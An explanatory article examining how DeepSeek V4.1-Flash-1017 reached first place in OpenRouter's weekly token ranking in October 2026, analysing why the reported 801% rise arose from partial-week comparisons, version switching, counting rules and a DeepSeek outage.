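# DeepSeek V4.1-Flash's 801% weekly rise to the top of OpenRouter's token ranking, October 2026

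## What was reported on 26 October 2026

The Chinese company DeepSeek released the language model DeepSeek V4.1-Flash-1017 on 17 October 2026. In the week of 19 to 25 October, the model processed 33.6 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to hundreds of AI models. A token is a unit of text, often a short word or part of a word. The total was 801% higher than the week before and put the model first in OpenRouter's weekly ranking. Chinese models also took the next four places.

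An 801% increase means the new weekly total was about nine times the previous week's. The previous total was small because the model came out on a Saturday and that week ended the next day.

宋 (2026), in *DeepSeek一款大模型单周调用量，登顶全球第一*, reported the figure for National Business Daily (每日经济新闻), a Chinese financial newspaper, at half past twelve on Monday 26 October. The title translates roughly as "One DeepSeek model's weekly usage reaches first place worldwide". The article covered the first five places and the eighth. That evening 第一财经's *DeepSeek调用量连续三周全球第一* (2026) added the sixth and seventh; 第一财经 is the Chinese name of Yicai, a financial news company. Together they give this ranking:

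| Rank | Model | Developer | Tokens, 19 to 25 October | Change on the week before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | DeepSeek V4.1-Flash-1017 | DeepSeek | 33.6 trillion | +801% |
| 2 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | 18 trillion | −45% |
| 3 | MiniMax M3.1 Flash (free) | MiniMax | 13.7 trillion | not given |
| 4 | GLM 5.3 Flash | Zhipu (Z.ai) | 13.2 trillion | +8% |
| 5 | Hy4 preview | Tencent | 8.97 trillion | +19% |
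| 6 | GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI | 8.35 trillion | not given |
| 7 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 8.27 trillion | not given |

First place had more tokens than second and third place combined, and about four times as many as GPT-6 Luna, the highest American model. The first two rows are versions of the same model, which OpenRouter ranks separately. DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash on 10 September (from here on, the September version) and updated it on 17 October (the October version). By 第一财经's count this was DeepSeek's third week in a row at the top, so the October version took first place from the September version. The third row also needs caution, because it is a free variant of M3.1 Flash, which MiniMax had released only on 19 October.

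### Tokens, providers and open weights

Programs send text to a language model through an API, an interface that lets one piece of software make requests of another. Each AI company has its own API, accounts and prices, so a developer who wants to try ten companies' models would ordinarily have to deal with all ten. OpenRouter offers a single API for all of them and passes each request on. The programmer Simon Willison, who wrote a plug-in for the service, says in *Usage charts for my LLM tool against OpenRouter* that it "proxies requests" to a large number of models and publishes statistics on which are the most popular.

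OpenRouter has grown quickly. *State of AI* (Aubakirova and Midha, 2025), a study that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz published in December 2025, counted more than 300 models and 5 million developers. By August 2026, OpenRouter had over 400 models and about 8 million registered users, according to the Chinese technology site IT Home (IT之家, *OpenRouter称上周DeepSeek-V4-Flash调用量位居榜首*, 2026).

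OpenRouter sends each request to a provider, a company that runs the model on its own computers and sells access to it. OpenRouter's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, its page for the September version, lists 25 providers, including CoreWeave, Fireworks and DeepInfra. A developer can ask for the cheapest or fastest provider, or let OpenRouter balance price and speed. If one provider returns an error, OpenRouter tries another.

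Many companies can sell the same model because DeepSeek publishes its weights, the numbers a model acquires in training that determine how it responds. Anyone with enough hardware can download and run a model with open weights. DeepSeek released the September version under the MIT License, which allows commercial use, as Franzen (2026) noted in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*. DeepSeek put the October version on the download site Hugging Face under the same licence. OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the weights of GPT-6 Luna and Claude Opus 5.5.

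The 33.6 trillion tokens are those the model processed, whichever company's machines it ran on. Some may have gone through DeepSeek's own servers and earned DeepSeek money. The rest went through other providers, who owe DeepSeek nothing under the licence.

### DeepSeek and its releases in 2026

The Yicai article *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash转正，模型价格战继续* (刘, 2026) reported that Tencent, which developed Hy4 preview, the fifth-placed model in the table, put about 10 billion yuan into DeepSeek's first funding round and is its largest outside investor. The article also mentioned market reports of a second round at a valuation of about 500 billion yuan and of plans for a stock market listing. DeepSeek had not commented on these reports.

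The model names are easy to confuse. "V4" and "V4.1" are generations, "Pro" is the larger and "Flash" the smaller and cheaper model within a generation, and a four-digit ending such as "1017" is a date, here 17 October. DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026) has these releases in the two generations:

- **24 April:** V4-Pro and V4-Flash, as previews.
- **31 July:** the official V4-Flash, also called V4-Flash-0731. DeepSeek kept the architecture and size of the preview and redid only the later stage of training.
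- **13 August:** the official V4-Pro. DeepSeek announced separate peak and off-peak prices at the same time.
- **21 August:** V4-Flash-Vision-Exp, an experimental model that also accepts images.
- **10 September:** V4.1-Flash, the September version, with a new architecture and lower prices.
- **17 October:** V4.1-Flash-1017, the October version.

DeepSeek (2026) mentioned a coming V4.1-Pro in its September announcement, but the change log had no entry for it by 13 November. Flash was therefore the only V4.1 model during the ranking period.

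The October release was modest by DeepSeek's standards. vLLM's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, a set-up guide for vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running models, classes it as a minor update to the weights. DeepSeek left its prices alone, and developers who used its API did not have to change anything to get the new version. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Pushes Out Updated AI Model It Says is Faster, Leaner* (2026) quoted posts on X in which the company promised "stronger benchmark performance, faster task completion, and shorter outputs". Shorter outputs would by themselves lower the number of tokens each task uses, so the rise in total tokens probably did not come from a wordier model.

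### From OpenRouter's page to the headlines

All the reports draw on OpenRouter's public rankings page, which ranks models by the number of tokens they processed through its API, counting both input and output. The page also shows the percentage change in each model's total from the previous period. Anyone may republish the data with attribution. The 33.6 trillion tokens and the 801% rise come from this page, as do the other models' totals in the table.

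宋 described the national and overall totals as the newspaper's own calculations from OpenRouter's data. They were 188 trillion tokens for all models (up 14.63%), 93.54 trillion for Chinese models and 22.47 trillion for American ones. The Chinese total is exactly the sum of the figures for the five Chinese models at the top of the ranking and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Flash, in eighth place with 6.07 trillion. It therefore leaves out every Chinese model ranked below those six.

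National Business Daily regularly publishes a tally like this. Five weeks earlier, 宋 (2026), in *是美国的4.7倍！中国AI大模型周调用量连续二十一周领跑*, reported that the September version ranked first in its second week after release, with 15.8 trillion tokens, up 219%. The October rise was therefore not the first very large weekly increase for a newly released DeepSeek model.

第一财经 repeated the newspaper's totals about seven hours later with rounded percentages, presenting them as data from OpenRouter without mentioning National Business Daily. The next day Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Ranks First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* attributed everything to "data OpenRouter released yesterday". *DeepSeek、週間Token消費量で世界首位 前週比801％増* (2026), from the Japanese edition of People's Daily Online (人民網日本語版), has the 801% in its headline, but its text is more careful and describes the totals as estimates based on OpenRouter's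 data. Its totals match the newspaper's to the second decimal place. The other outlets may have copied the newspaper's sums or redone the simple arithmetic themselves.

These reports do not confirm one another, since they are all based on the same page. A separate weekly tally, DoNews' *周Token消耗榜丨DeepSeek独占平台四分之一，三位匿名模型“转正”后走向分化*, published on 3 November, lists 51.6 trillion tokens for the two V4.1 versions together in the week of 19 to 25 October, which matches 33.6 plus 18. This is good evidence that the newspaper copied OpenRouter's numbers correctly, but no evidence that the count itself is right, because DoNews also used OpenRouter's data.

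The 188 trillion total covers only OpenRouter, although 宋 described it as the total usage of AI models worldwide and the Japanese headline put DeepSeek first in the world. 第一财经 did warn readers that OpenRouter's data leave out requests sent directly to a developer's own API, as well as traffic on cloud platforms, private installations and consumer apps, so they cannot stand in for shares of the world market. The term "call volume", Yicai Global's translation of the Chinese 调用量, can also mislead, because the ranking counts tokens rather than calls. A call is one request to a model, and a single call to the September version can contain anywhere from a few dozen tokens to about a million.

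### How much is 33.6 trillion tokens?

A weekly total of 33.6 trillion tokens averages about 56 million tokens a second. By a common rule of thumb, a token is about three-quarters of an English word, so that is about 42 million words a second, or more than 400 novels of 100,000 words each. Programs were sending most of this text to the model, much of it many times over.

The number is also large for OpenRouter, at 18% of all the tokens the service handled that week. An earlier DeepSeek model came first at the start of August with far fewer, 7.22 trillion, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek V4 Flash tops OpenRouter weekly ranking with 7.22 trillion tokens* (2026). By 第一财经's figures, all the models on OpenRouter together processed 5.51 trillion tokens in a week in late October 2025, and V4.1-Flash alone was now processing six times that.

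The October version averaged 4.8 trillion tokens a day, less than OpenAI's API alone was already handling a year earlier. In their December 2025 study, Aubakirova and Midha put the API's traffic at about 8.6 trillion tokens a day, excluding ChatGPT. Most of the world's AI traffic does not go through OpenRouter, so a model can lead its ranking by a wide margin without leading anywhere else.

The meaning of the 801% figure depends on OpenRouter's counting rules, which determine what enters a total and which versions of a model are listed separately. DeepSeek V4.1-Flash's total grew ninefold in a week when the service as a whole grew by less than 15%, so either a lot of new work arrived at once or existing work moved from elsewhere. It is harder to tell what a token count can show about the standing of Chinese and American models, how much their developers earn, how good the work is and whether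 the demand will last.

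## How OpenRouter counts tokens and ranks models

When a coding agent sends OpenRouter a request for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, OpenRouter has to choose a provider to run the model. According to OpenRouter's *Provider Routing*, it first sets aside any provider that had significant outages in the last 30 seconds. It then picks randomly among the cheapest of the rest, weighting each by the inverse square of its price. A provider that charges $1 per million tokens is therefore nine times as likely to get the request as one that charges $3. A provider that charges $2 but had recent outages comes last, after the $3 provider.

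On 17 October, OpenRouter listed only one provider for the October version, DeepSeek itself, so every request went to the company's own servers. Other providers could add the model later, since its weights were public.

The provider runs the model and returns the answer with the number of tokens it processed. OpenRouter uses that number to calculate the cost, deducts it from the developer's credit and records the request. The record contains the time, the model and the token counts, but not the text unless the developer has agreed to have it stored. OpenRouter builds its rankings from these records. Customers who pay by the token have an interest in spotting wrong counts, which is a reason to trust the rankings, although this check is missing for free models.

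### What counts as a token processed

Each model's total is the sum of its prompt tokens (everything the program sends) and its completion tokens (everything the model produces). Completion tokens include reasoning, the working text that many models write before they answer. Aubakirova and Midha, whose study used the same records, also counted reasoning as completion tokens. If an agent sends 40,000 tokens of code and the model writes 1,500 tokens of reasoning and a 500-token answer, the request adds 42,000 tokens to the model's total, though the developer may read only the answer.

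OpenRouter's ranking appears to count repeated text every time it is sent. Providers can store a recently processed prompt and reuse the work when the same text comes back, which they call a cache hit. OpenRouter's *Usage Accounting* includes these cached tokens in the prompt count, and the ranking rules list no deduction for them. On release day, DeepSeek charged a fiftieth of its normal input price for a cached token, so tokens in the ranking can differ greatly in price and in the computing they require. OpenRouter also has a feature that calls a model several times to answer one request, and it records each call separately.

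OpenRouter totals token counts by day in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), so each day ends at 8 a.m. in Beijing and, in October, at 8 p.m. in New York. Work that an American developer does late on Sunday evening counts towards Monday and the following week.

### Separate entries for versions and free variants

OpenRouter gives each variant of a model its own total and marks variants with suffixes on the model's name. The suffix ":free" marks a free version with limits on the number of requests, and ":batch" marks a version priced for bulk jobs. Both have their own entries in the catalogue, as do dated releases such as the September and October versions. Two other suffixes, ":nitro" and ":floor", only tell OpenRouter to prefer fast or cheap providers, so their tokens presumably count toward the ordinary model's total.

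Ranking models in the same family separately can change which one comes first. In OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings*, with data up to 15 September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna ranked first with 17.4 trillion tokens for the week. Three DeepSeek Flash models ranked third, fifth and seventh, with 11.5, 8.02 and 4.32 trillion. Their combined 23.8 trillion would have put DeepSeek first in a ranking by model family.

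Separate rows for free and paid variants are more useful to the reader than a combined row because they show how much of a model's use is free. In the seven days to 27 October, the free variant of MiniMax M3.1 Flash had 12.6 trillion tokens and the paid one had 1.47 trillion, so about nine-tenths of the model's use on OpenRouter was free.

### Private requests and unnamed models

OpenRouter leaves requests that a user or app keeps private out of all its totals, and it does not publish how many there are. The published totals are therefore lower than OpenRouter's real traffic by an unknown amount, and the shortfall may differ between models. For example, a model favoured by banks or hospitals could have a larger share of its tokens left out than one popular with hobbyists.

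The main chart on the rankings page names nine models and groups the rest as "Others". The National Business Daily's October totals for Chinese and American models left out about 72 trillion tokens, or 38% of the service's total. A similar count in November, Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026), compared the Chinese and American models among the top nine for the week ended 22 November.

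Journalists can count more than nine models by using an OpenRouter dataset that lists the top 50 for each day and groups the rest in one extra row. Anyone with an OpenRouter account can download it, and a count of Chinese and American models based on it would leave far less in the "Others" group.

### Each company's tokens are different

A tokenizer is the part of a model's software that cuts text into tokens, using a fixed vocabulary of text pieces that the developer chooses before training the model. A common word may be one piece in one vocabulary and two or three in another, so the token count for a given text varies from model to model (OpenAI, *What are tokens and how to count them?*).

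OpenRouter uses the token counts reported by providers such as Anthropic and OpenAI without converting them to a common unit, and it warns that tokens from different providers are "not directly comparable". If one company's tokenizer splits a text into 1,200 tokens and another's splits it into 1,000, the first company's model shows 20% more use for the same text.

Differences between tokenizers matter more when models have similar token totals. The October version had about four times as many tokens as GPT-6 Luna, and tokenizers alone are unlikely to explain a gap that large on ordinary text. But Hy4 preview, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Opus 5.5, in fifth to seventh place, were within 9% of one another, so a fairly small difference between tokenizers could change their order. The 801% figure is not affected because it compares the October version with itself.

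Models also differ in how much they write. In tests by the firm Artificial Analysis, which 宋 reported in September, V4.1 Flash used about 89,000 output tokens per task, 44% more than the V4 Flash release of 31 July, which used about 62,000. The ranking counts all the extra output as use. The total counted per task probably rose by less than 44%, because the ranking also includes prompts, and the tests did not show those growing at the same rate.

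### Calendar weeks and moving weeks

The news reports use calendar weeks, from Monday to Sunday, such as Yicai Global's "week ended Oct. 25". The "This Week" tab on OpenRouter's leaderboard instead covers the seven days ending with the most recent complete day.

The last seven complete days match the calendar week just ended only on Mondays, UTC. The National Business Daily published its October article on a Monday, four and a half hours after Sunday's count closed. Anyone who checked the page a day later would have found different numbers. By 27 October, OpenRouter was showing 35.4 trillion tokens for the October version and a rise of 382%, compared with the newspaper's 801%.

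The tab's name can mislead reporters too. In August, *超7万亿！DeepSeek V4 Flash单周调用量登顶全球第一*, a Jiemian News article republished by the financial site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻), reported 7.22 trillion tokens for the first DeepSeek V4 Flash release from 27 July to 2 August. It added that the model was already at 6.92 trillion in "this week's" ranking as of Wednesday 5 August. Under the leaderboard's rule, the second figure also covers seven days, five of which are included in the first, but a reader would think the model had nearly matched a full week's use in under three days.

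Another tab, "Trending", ranks models by the percentage change in tokens between the previous seven days and the last seven. OpenRouter includes only models with at least a million tokens in the last seven days, "so that a small base cannot produce a large percentage". The minimum does not fully prevent this, because it applies to the current week, while the percentage is calculated from the week before. The October list included a batch variant of Codestral, Mistral's coding model, with a rise of more than 999% and only 6.33 million tokens. OpenRouter marks a model with no earlier use as "new" and gives no percentage, but a model with even a day or two of earlier use gets one.

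OpenRouter also sometimes changes what its rankings page shows. In September the main chart named ten models, and by late October it named nine. The "Today" tab used to cover the last complete UTC day, but in a later copy of the page, OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings*, it covers the last 24 complete hours. Figures from different months may therefore not cover the same kind of period.

### Tokens are not users or money

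In the notes under its October leaderboard, OpenRouter explains that two of the charts count tokens and a third, on market share, counts requests. It adds, "None of them measures users or spend." In September, OpenRouter said that the rankings measure adoption, not quality, and do not cover the whole market. It also said that a higher token total does not by itself mean that developers prefer a model for a given task.

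A model can handle a large number of requests and still rank low by tokens. In the week of 19 October, Typesafe's Jev 1.13 handled 603 million requests in OpenRouter's 10K context group, which covers fairly short requests, compared with 215 million for the October version of V4.1 Flash. Jev did not make the top ten by tokens, because many short requests can add up to less text than a smaller number of very long ones.

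The number of users is even harder to find, because a thousand people asking short questions can produce the same total as one company running agents all night. OpenRouter publishes a list of the apps that send it the most tokens. According to OpenRouter's *App Attribution*, the list includes only public apps that identify themselves in their requests. Tokens from programs that do not identify themselves still count towards a model's total, but the list does not show where those tokens come from.

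### Traffic that OpenRouter does not see

OpenRouter can count only the requests that pass through it. 第一财经 listed the resulting gaps as direct use of a developer's API, cloud platforms, private installations and consumer apps. A consumer app's requests do count if the app sends them through OpenRouter.

Tokens count toward the ranking if the request goes through OpenRouter, regardless of who bills the developer. Developers can give OpenRouter their own key from a provider, so that the provider charges them directly while OpenRouter still passes the requests on. By the wording of the rules, those tokens should count.

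OpenRouter adds nothing to the providers' rates but charges a 5.5% fee when a customer buys credit. For someone who switches between models, one account and automatic fallbacks may well be worth the fee, but a company that spends millions on a single model has good reason to buy directly from its maker. So people who change models easily probably make up a larger share of OpenRouter's customers than of the whole market, and the largest buyers a smaller share.

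Aubakirova and Midha reported that OpenRouter was handling a little over 1 trillion tokens a day in late 2025, roughly an eighth of their figure for OpenAI's API. In the week of 19 October 2026, OpenRouter averaged about 27 trillion a day. Other services may also have grown over that year, so we cannot calculate OpenRouter's current market share from the old ratio.

OpenCode is an open-source coding agent that also sells access to models. Its team announced that DeepSeek V4 Flash, an earlier Flash model, had processed 8 trillion tokens on its platform on 1 August 2026 alone. Free trials accounted for 5 trillion of these, and developers paid for the other 3 trillion. On OpenRouter, the model processed 7.22 trillion tokens in the whole week from 27 July to 2 August, according to TechNode's report on the announcement.

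The coding tool OpenCode thus handled more of the model's tokens in a day than OpenRouter did in a week. OpenRouter averaged about 1 trillion of the model's tokens a day, and even the paid part of OpenCode's traffic was three times as large. All the models on OpenRouter together processed 56.8 trillion tokens that week, or 8.1 trillion a day, almost exactly the daily figure OpenCode reported for this one model.

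The comparison has weak points. OpenCode's number comes from its own announcement and covers a single day when usage had jumped, with free trials accounting for most of it. Usage on a typical day may have been much lower. The 7.22 trillion also seems to exclude the new V4 Flash release of 31 July, which OpenRouter ranked separately. That release had 3.45 trillion tokens in 华尔街见闻's seven-day figures for 5 August, which include the release's first days. Even if all of those tokens belonged to the earlier week, OpenRouter's total for both releases would be under 10.7 trillion, and OpenCode would have handled the equivalent of three-quarters of that in one day.

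### Who uses OpenRouter

The fullest description of OpenRouter's customers is the *State of AI* study. Aubakirova and Midha wrote it with three OpenRouter employees, so it is partly the company's own account. They had records of billions of requests, totaling more than 100 trillion tokens, but not their text. Most of their analysis covers 3 November 2024 to 30 November 2025. Like the rankings, the study uses UTC and adds prompt and completion tokens together, including in its weekly totals.

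The study estimated what people used the models for from labels that OpenRouter had produced for about 0.25% of prompts and answers. A Google text classifier assigned each sampled prompt to subjects such as programming or role-playing games, using up to the first 1,000 characters, and the study excluded labels with less than 50% confidence. These labels go back only to May 2025. Long agent prompts often open with standard instructions, so the first 1,000 characters may contain little about the task. OpenRouter still uses a sample to count tokens by subject, and its documentation describes those numbers as weekly estimates, unlike the exact totals in the main ranking.

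The study inferred users' locations from the billing address on each account. By this measure, more than half of the use came from outside the United States. The study acknowledges that this method has errors, since people share accounts or pay through third parties, and a multinational company may have one billing address for staff in many countries. The address also gives the location of the payer rather than the model's developer, so the Chinese models in the ranking may have customers anywhere.

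The study calls OpenRouter "a representative lens" on how people use language models, because of its size and global reach. It does not test this against data from other services, and even a large service can be unrepresentative, since customers choose OpenRouter for particular reasons. The data are also out of date, ending eleven months before the October ranking and before any of that ranking's top seven models existed. Chinese open-weight models averaged about 13% of weekly tokens over the study's year, while the two versions of V4.1 Flash alone had 27% in the week of 19 October 2026.

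## Why the increase came out at 801%

The 801% figure compares a full week of the October version's use with a week in which developers could use it for two days at most. Some of the increase also came from developers who switched from the September version. Combined use of the two versions rose by about 41%, which is a large increase for a model that already ranked first but only a twentieth of the headline figure.

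### Two days against seven

According to DoNews' *周Token消耗榜丨164万亿近期首次回落，DeepSeek宕机与上新同步上演*, the October version entered the ranking in eleventh place, with 3.72 trillion tokens for the weekend of 17 and 18 October. Dividing the next week's total by this one gives:

33.6 ÷ 3.72 = 9.03, or an increase of 803%

OpenRouter rounds both totals, so the true increase could be anywhere from 801% to 806%, a range that includes the published figure.

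The total rose ninefold because the second count covered seven days instead of two and because average daily use increased. The longer period alone would have made the total 3.5 times as large, a 250% increase, even if daily use had stayed the same. The daily average also rose from about 1.9 trillion tokens to 4.8 trillion, or by a factor of 2.58. Multiplying 3.5 by 2.58 gives 9.03.

The 158% rise in the daily average is probably too high as well. DeepSeek's change log gives the release date but not the hour, and the model was presumably not available for all of Saturday. The daily average rose by 94% if the model was in use for a day and a half before the week ended, and by 29% if it was in use for only one day.

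The same problem affected the September version, but less. It came out on a Thursday, so its first week had up to four days of use, and National Business Daily reported a 219% rise in its second week. Assuming four full days of use in the first week, the daily average rose by about 82%. The October version's daily average grew faster, but much of the difference between 219% and 801% comes from the day of the week on which DeepSeek released each model.

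OpenRouter's minimum of a million tokens for its "Trending" list does not apply to the earlier week. Applying it there would not have helped, because the problem was the number of days, and the October version's 3.72 trillion tokens would have passed almost any threshold.

### How 801% became 382%

By 27 October, OpenRouter's page showed an increase of 382%, so the new seven-day total of 35.4 trillion tokens was 4.82 times the old one. The old total must therefore have been about 7.3 trillion, roughly twice the 3.72 trillion on which the 801% increase was based.

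Other numbers on OpenRouter's page show which days it was comparing. The thirty-day total of 42.7 trillion tokens covers everything the October version had processed since its release. Subtracting 3.72 trillion for the launch weekend and 33.6 trillion for the following week leaves 5.4 trillion. The page gave 5.42 trillion for the most recent complete day, so that day was Monday 26 October. It was therefore comparing 20 to 26 October with 13 to 19 October.

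The earlier period now included Monday 19 October, the model's third day. The model processed about 3.6 trillion tokens that day, nearly as many as in the whole launch weekend. Moving the comparison forward by one day cut the percentage increase by more than half, although the seven-day total rose by 5%.

The same figures give a rough history of the model's first ten days:

| Dates | Tokens | Average per day |
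|---|---|---|
| 17 and 18 October | 3.72 trillion | 1.9 trillion |
| 19 October | 3.6 trillion | 3.6 trillion |
| 20 to 24 October | 24.2 trillion | 4.8 trillion |
| 25 October | 5.8 trillion | 5.8 trillion |
| 26 October | 5.42 trillion | 5.4 trillion |

(The figure for 25 October comes from the page's statement that use on 26 October was 6% lower than the day before.)

Use was therefore still rising during the week of the 801% increase. People working less at weekends probably doesn't fully explain the low figure for the launch weekend, since Sunday 25 October was busier than the Monday after it.

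The same page correctly showed the October version as up 382% for the week, down 6% for the day and "new" for the month. The seven-day total for the free variant of MiniMax M3.1 Flash fell from 13.7 trillion tokens to 12.6 trillion when the period moved forward by a day. The page still showed an increase of more than 999%, because the earlier period used for comparison included only the model's first day, 19 October.

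For the October version, this distortion lasted until 31 October, when the rolling comparison first had seven full days of use in both periods.

### Both versions together

Adding the two versions together removes most of the problem, because the September version had been available for weeks. According to vLLM's set-up guide, the October version also has the same tokenizer and prompt encoding, so a given text produces the same number of tokens in either version.

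The total for the week of 5 to 11 October, before the October version existed, comes from *周Token消耗榜丨阶跃星辰冲进前四* (2026), an article that the Chinese business outlet 壹览商业 posted on the financial site 中金在线:

| Week | October version | September version | Both versions | All models on OpenRouter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 11 October | none | 41 trillion | 41 trillion | 172 trillion |
| 12 to 18 October | 3.72 trillion | 32.8 trillion | 36.5 trillion | 164 trillion |
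| 19 to 25 October | 33.6 trillion | 18 trillion | 51.6 trillion | 188 trillion |

Combined token use of the two versions rose 41% from the week before. That earlier week had been weak, so 4.5 trillion of the 15.1 trillion extra tokens only returned V4.1 Flash to its level of 5 to 11 October. Measured from that level, the rise was 26% over two weeks. Across the three weeks, the model's share of all tokens on OpenRouter went from 24% to 22% and then to 27%.

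Comparing single days gives an even lower figure. The same calculation from moving totals that was used for the October version gives the September version about 6 trillion tokens on Monday 12 October, give or take half a trillion because of rounding, and 2.8 trillion a week later. Adding the October version's 3.6 trillion gives V4.1 Flash about 6.4 trillion on Monday 19 October, so its total use had barely changed in a week. By Monday 26 October it had reached 7.6 trillion, 19% more than the previous Monday.

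Requests grew less than tokens. OpenRouter's market share chart, which counts requests, shows that DeepSeek's requests rose 16% in the week of 19 October. That figure includes older models as well as V4.1 Flash, so it is not directly comparable with the 41%. Still, it suggests that much of the extra volume came from longer requests rather than more requests.

### How much was switching?

The September version lost 14.8 trillion tokens in the week that the October version gained 29.9 trillion. Switching from the September version therefore explains at most about half of the gain, and less if some of the lost usage moved to other companies' models or stopped.

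This limit assumes that the September version would otherwise have stayed at 32.8 trillion. It might instead have recovered to the 41 trillion of the week before, in which case up to 23 trillion tokens' worth of work moved to the new version, about three-quarters of the gain. The combined total does not depend on this assumption.

The other half of the gain may not all have been new work either. The four DeepSeek models in the top twenty processed 44.25 trillion tokens in the week to 18 October, so the two besides V4.1 Flash had about 7.7 trillion. Some of their users may have moved to the October version, but not all did. The V4 Flash release of 31 July still processed 625 billion tokens on 26 October.

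Users of other companies' models may also have switched. OpenRouter's total rose by 24 trillion tokens that week. V4.1 Flash gained 15.1 trillion and the free variant of MiniMax's new model gained 13.7 trillion, so the other models had a combined net loss of nearly 5 trillion. The largest loss was probably at Step 5 Preview, a model from the Chinese company StepFun. It had 8.84 trillion tokens in the week of 5 to 11 October, by 壹览商业's figures, and DoNews reported a rise of 30% the week after, to about 11.5 trillion. OpenRouter's thirty-day total for the model, 24.7 trillion, leaves only about 4.4 trillion for the days after 18 October, so its weekly total fell by at least 7 trillion. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Flash, which 宋 reported as down 39%, lost about 3.9 trillion. OpenRouter does not publish data on customers' moves between models, so these losses show only that there was work that could have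 moved to V4.1 Flash.

### How requests reach the new version

API requests specify a model by name, and the model behind some names changes over time. On DeepSeek's own API, "deepseek-flash" refers to the newest Flash model. When DeepSeek updated it on 17 October, every program using that name began getting the October version.

This automatic switch probably had little direct effect on the ranking, because most programs that use DeepSeek's name send their requests straight to DeepSeek. OpenRouter, which has its own names, added the October version under a new dated name on the day of the release and left "deepseek-v4.1-flash" pointing to the September version. The older name was still in use on 23 November, when OpenRouter counted 29 providers for it. DeepSeek was not among those listed.

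A developer who had chosen the September version by name therefore stayed on it until someone changed the name in the program's settings. OpenRouter also has the name "DeepSeek Flash Latest", which always leads to the newest Flash model. Programs that used it would have moved to the October version automatically. The ranking has no separate entry for this name, and its tokens presumably count toward whichever version answers.

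The speed of the switch suggests that not all of it came from individual developers editing their settings. The September version's daily use fell by more than half between Monday 12 October and Monday 19 October, two days after the update. It then fell much more slowly, to 2.2 trillion on 26 October. The early drop could have come from the "latest" name, from the makers of a few popular agent programs changing the default model for all their users at once, or from a small number of very large customers. The totals alone don't distinguish between these explanations.

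The switch also seems to have gone further for long requests than for short ones. In the week of 19 October, the October version received 215 million requests in OpenRouter's 10K context group, only slightly more than the September version's 201 million. By tokens, the October version led by 87%, so most of its lead must have come from longer requests, such as those that agents send.

A model's place in the ranking can partly reflect a default setting, because developers who compared both versions and chose the newer one are counted the same way as those who never noticed the update.

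### The plan to redirect V4 Pro requests

At least one report said that DeepSeek's plan to move users of the larger V4-Pro to V4.1 Flash also raised Flash's total. In its September release announcement, DeepSeek said it was phasing out V4-Pro. From noon Beijing time on 14 September, it would send all V4-Pro requests to V4.1 Flash and charge the lower Flash prices until V4.1-Pro came out.

DeepSeek dropped the plan before it took effect. On the evening of 11 September, 第一财经's *DeepSeek：9月14日后将继续提供V4 Pro的API调用服务* (2026) reported that the company would keep V4-Pro available after 14 September because users had asked for it. The change log lists the same decision, with billing unchanged.

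Those users were asking to keep a much more expensive model. IT之家's *DeepSeek将继续提供V4 Pro API调用服务* (2026) lists V4-Pro at 13.5 yuan per million output tokens in off-peak hours and V4.1 Flash at 4 yuan. New input cost 4.5 yuan and 1 yuan, respectively. So at least some customers did not see the cheaper model as a full replacement, even though DeepSeek reported better benchmark results for it.

A month later, 壹览商业 suggested that some of the September version's 41 trillion tokens might have come from DeepSeek redirecting all V4-Pro requests. The change log contradicts this, as does the DoNews report on the following week, which listed V4-Pro and V4.1 Flash as separate services that both failed on 15 October.

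Even if DeepSeek had gone ahead, the redirection would have started five weeks before the week of the 801% rise, so it could not explain a sudden increase in late October. It also might not have raised V4.1 Flash's total on OpenRouter, which could have kept recording those requests under V4-Pro, the name the developer asked for.

DeepSeek did carry out a smaller redirection on 10 September, when it retired V4-Flash and the experimental image model on its own API and temporarily sent requests for them to V4.1 Flash. V4-Flash still had its own traffic on OpenRouter in late October because its weights are public, so other providers could still offer it.

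### The outage of 15 October

DeepSeek also had one of its longest outages of the year in the week before the 801% rise. 刘 (2026) reported in *宕机近5小时，DeepSeek发放补偿，有人领到上千元* that the service was down from 8:11 a.m. to 1:04 p.m. Beijing time on Thursday 15 October, during the busiest part of the working morning in China. The outage affected both the chat service and the API. DeepSeek did not explain the cause, but said it would remove "single-point dependencies", meaning parts whose failure can bring down the whole system.

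The outage in the earlier week made the next week's increase look larger, but it explains at most about 15% of the fall in the September version's total. The outage lasted five hours, or about 3% of a week. At its rate of 5 to 11 October, the September version would have processed about 1.2 trillion tokens in that time, whereas its total fell by 8.2 trillion.

The real effect on OpenRouter was probably smaller. Many other companies ran the September version on their own machines, and OpenRouter could send them the requests that DeepSeek failed to answer. Some developers who normally went straight to DeepSeek may even have turned to OpenRouter that morning, which would have pushed its count up. (The October version would have been more exposed. It had DeepSeek as its only provider on OpenRouter at launch, so a similar failure two days later would have stopped it completely.)

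The launch weekend explains more of the fall. If all of the October version's 3.72 trillion tokens came from users of the September version, that accounts for 45% of the fall. Adding the largest possible effect of the outage still leaves about 3.3 trillion tokens unexplained.

Some developers may have stayed away for longer than five hours. The timing is consistent with this, as the September version was still at about 6 trillion tokens on the Monday before the outage and averaged only about 4.5 trillion a day over the rest of the week. But OpenRouter's total excluding both versions of V4.1 Flash also fell by about 3.5 trillion tokens that week, and a failure at DeepSeek is unlikely to have caused that.

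The outage did not affect the 3.72 trillion, because the October version came out two days later. It can only have affected the combined comparison, where adding the full 1.2 trillion back to the earlier week would lower the increase from 41% to about 37%.

### The refund

On the afternoon of the outage, DeepSeek announced that it would refund everything API customers had spent from 8 to 14 October. The refunds ranged from a few Chinese cents to more than 1,000 yuan (about $149), according to social media posts cited in Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Offers Compensation After Nearly Five-Hour Outage* (2026).

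DeepSeek paid the money as account credit. According to the notice, which 华尔街见闻 published in full, the credit would arrive automatically and DeepSeek would use it first for any later API charges. 刘 quoted a user as saying it had no expiry date. For a customer with steady use, it was worth about a week of free service.

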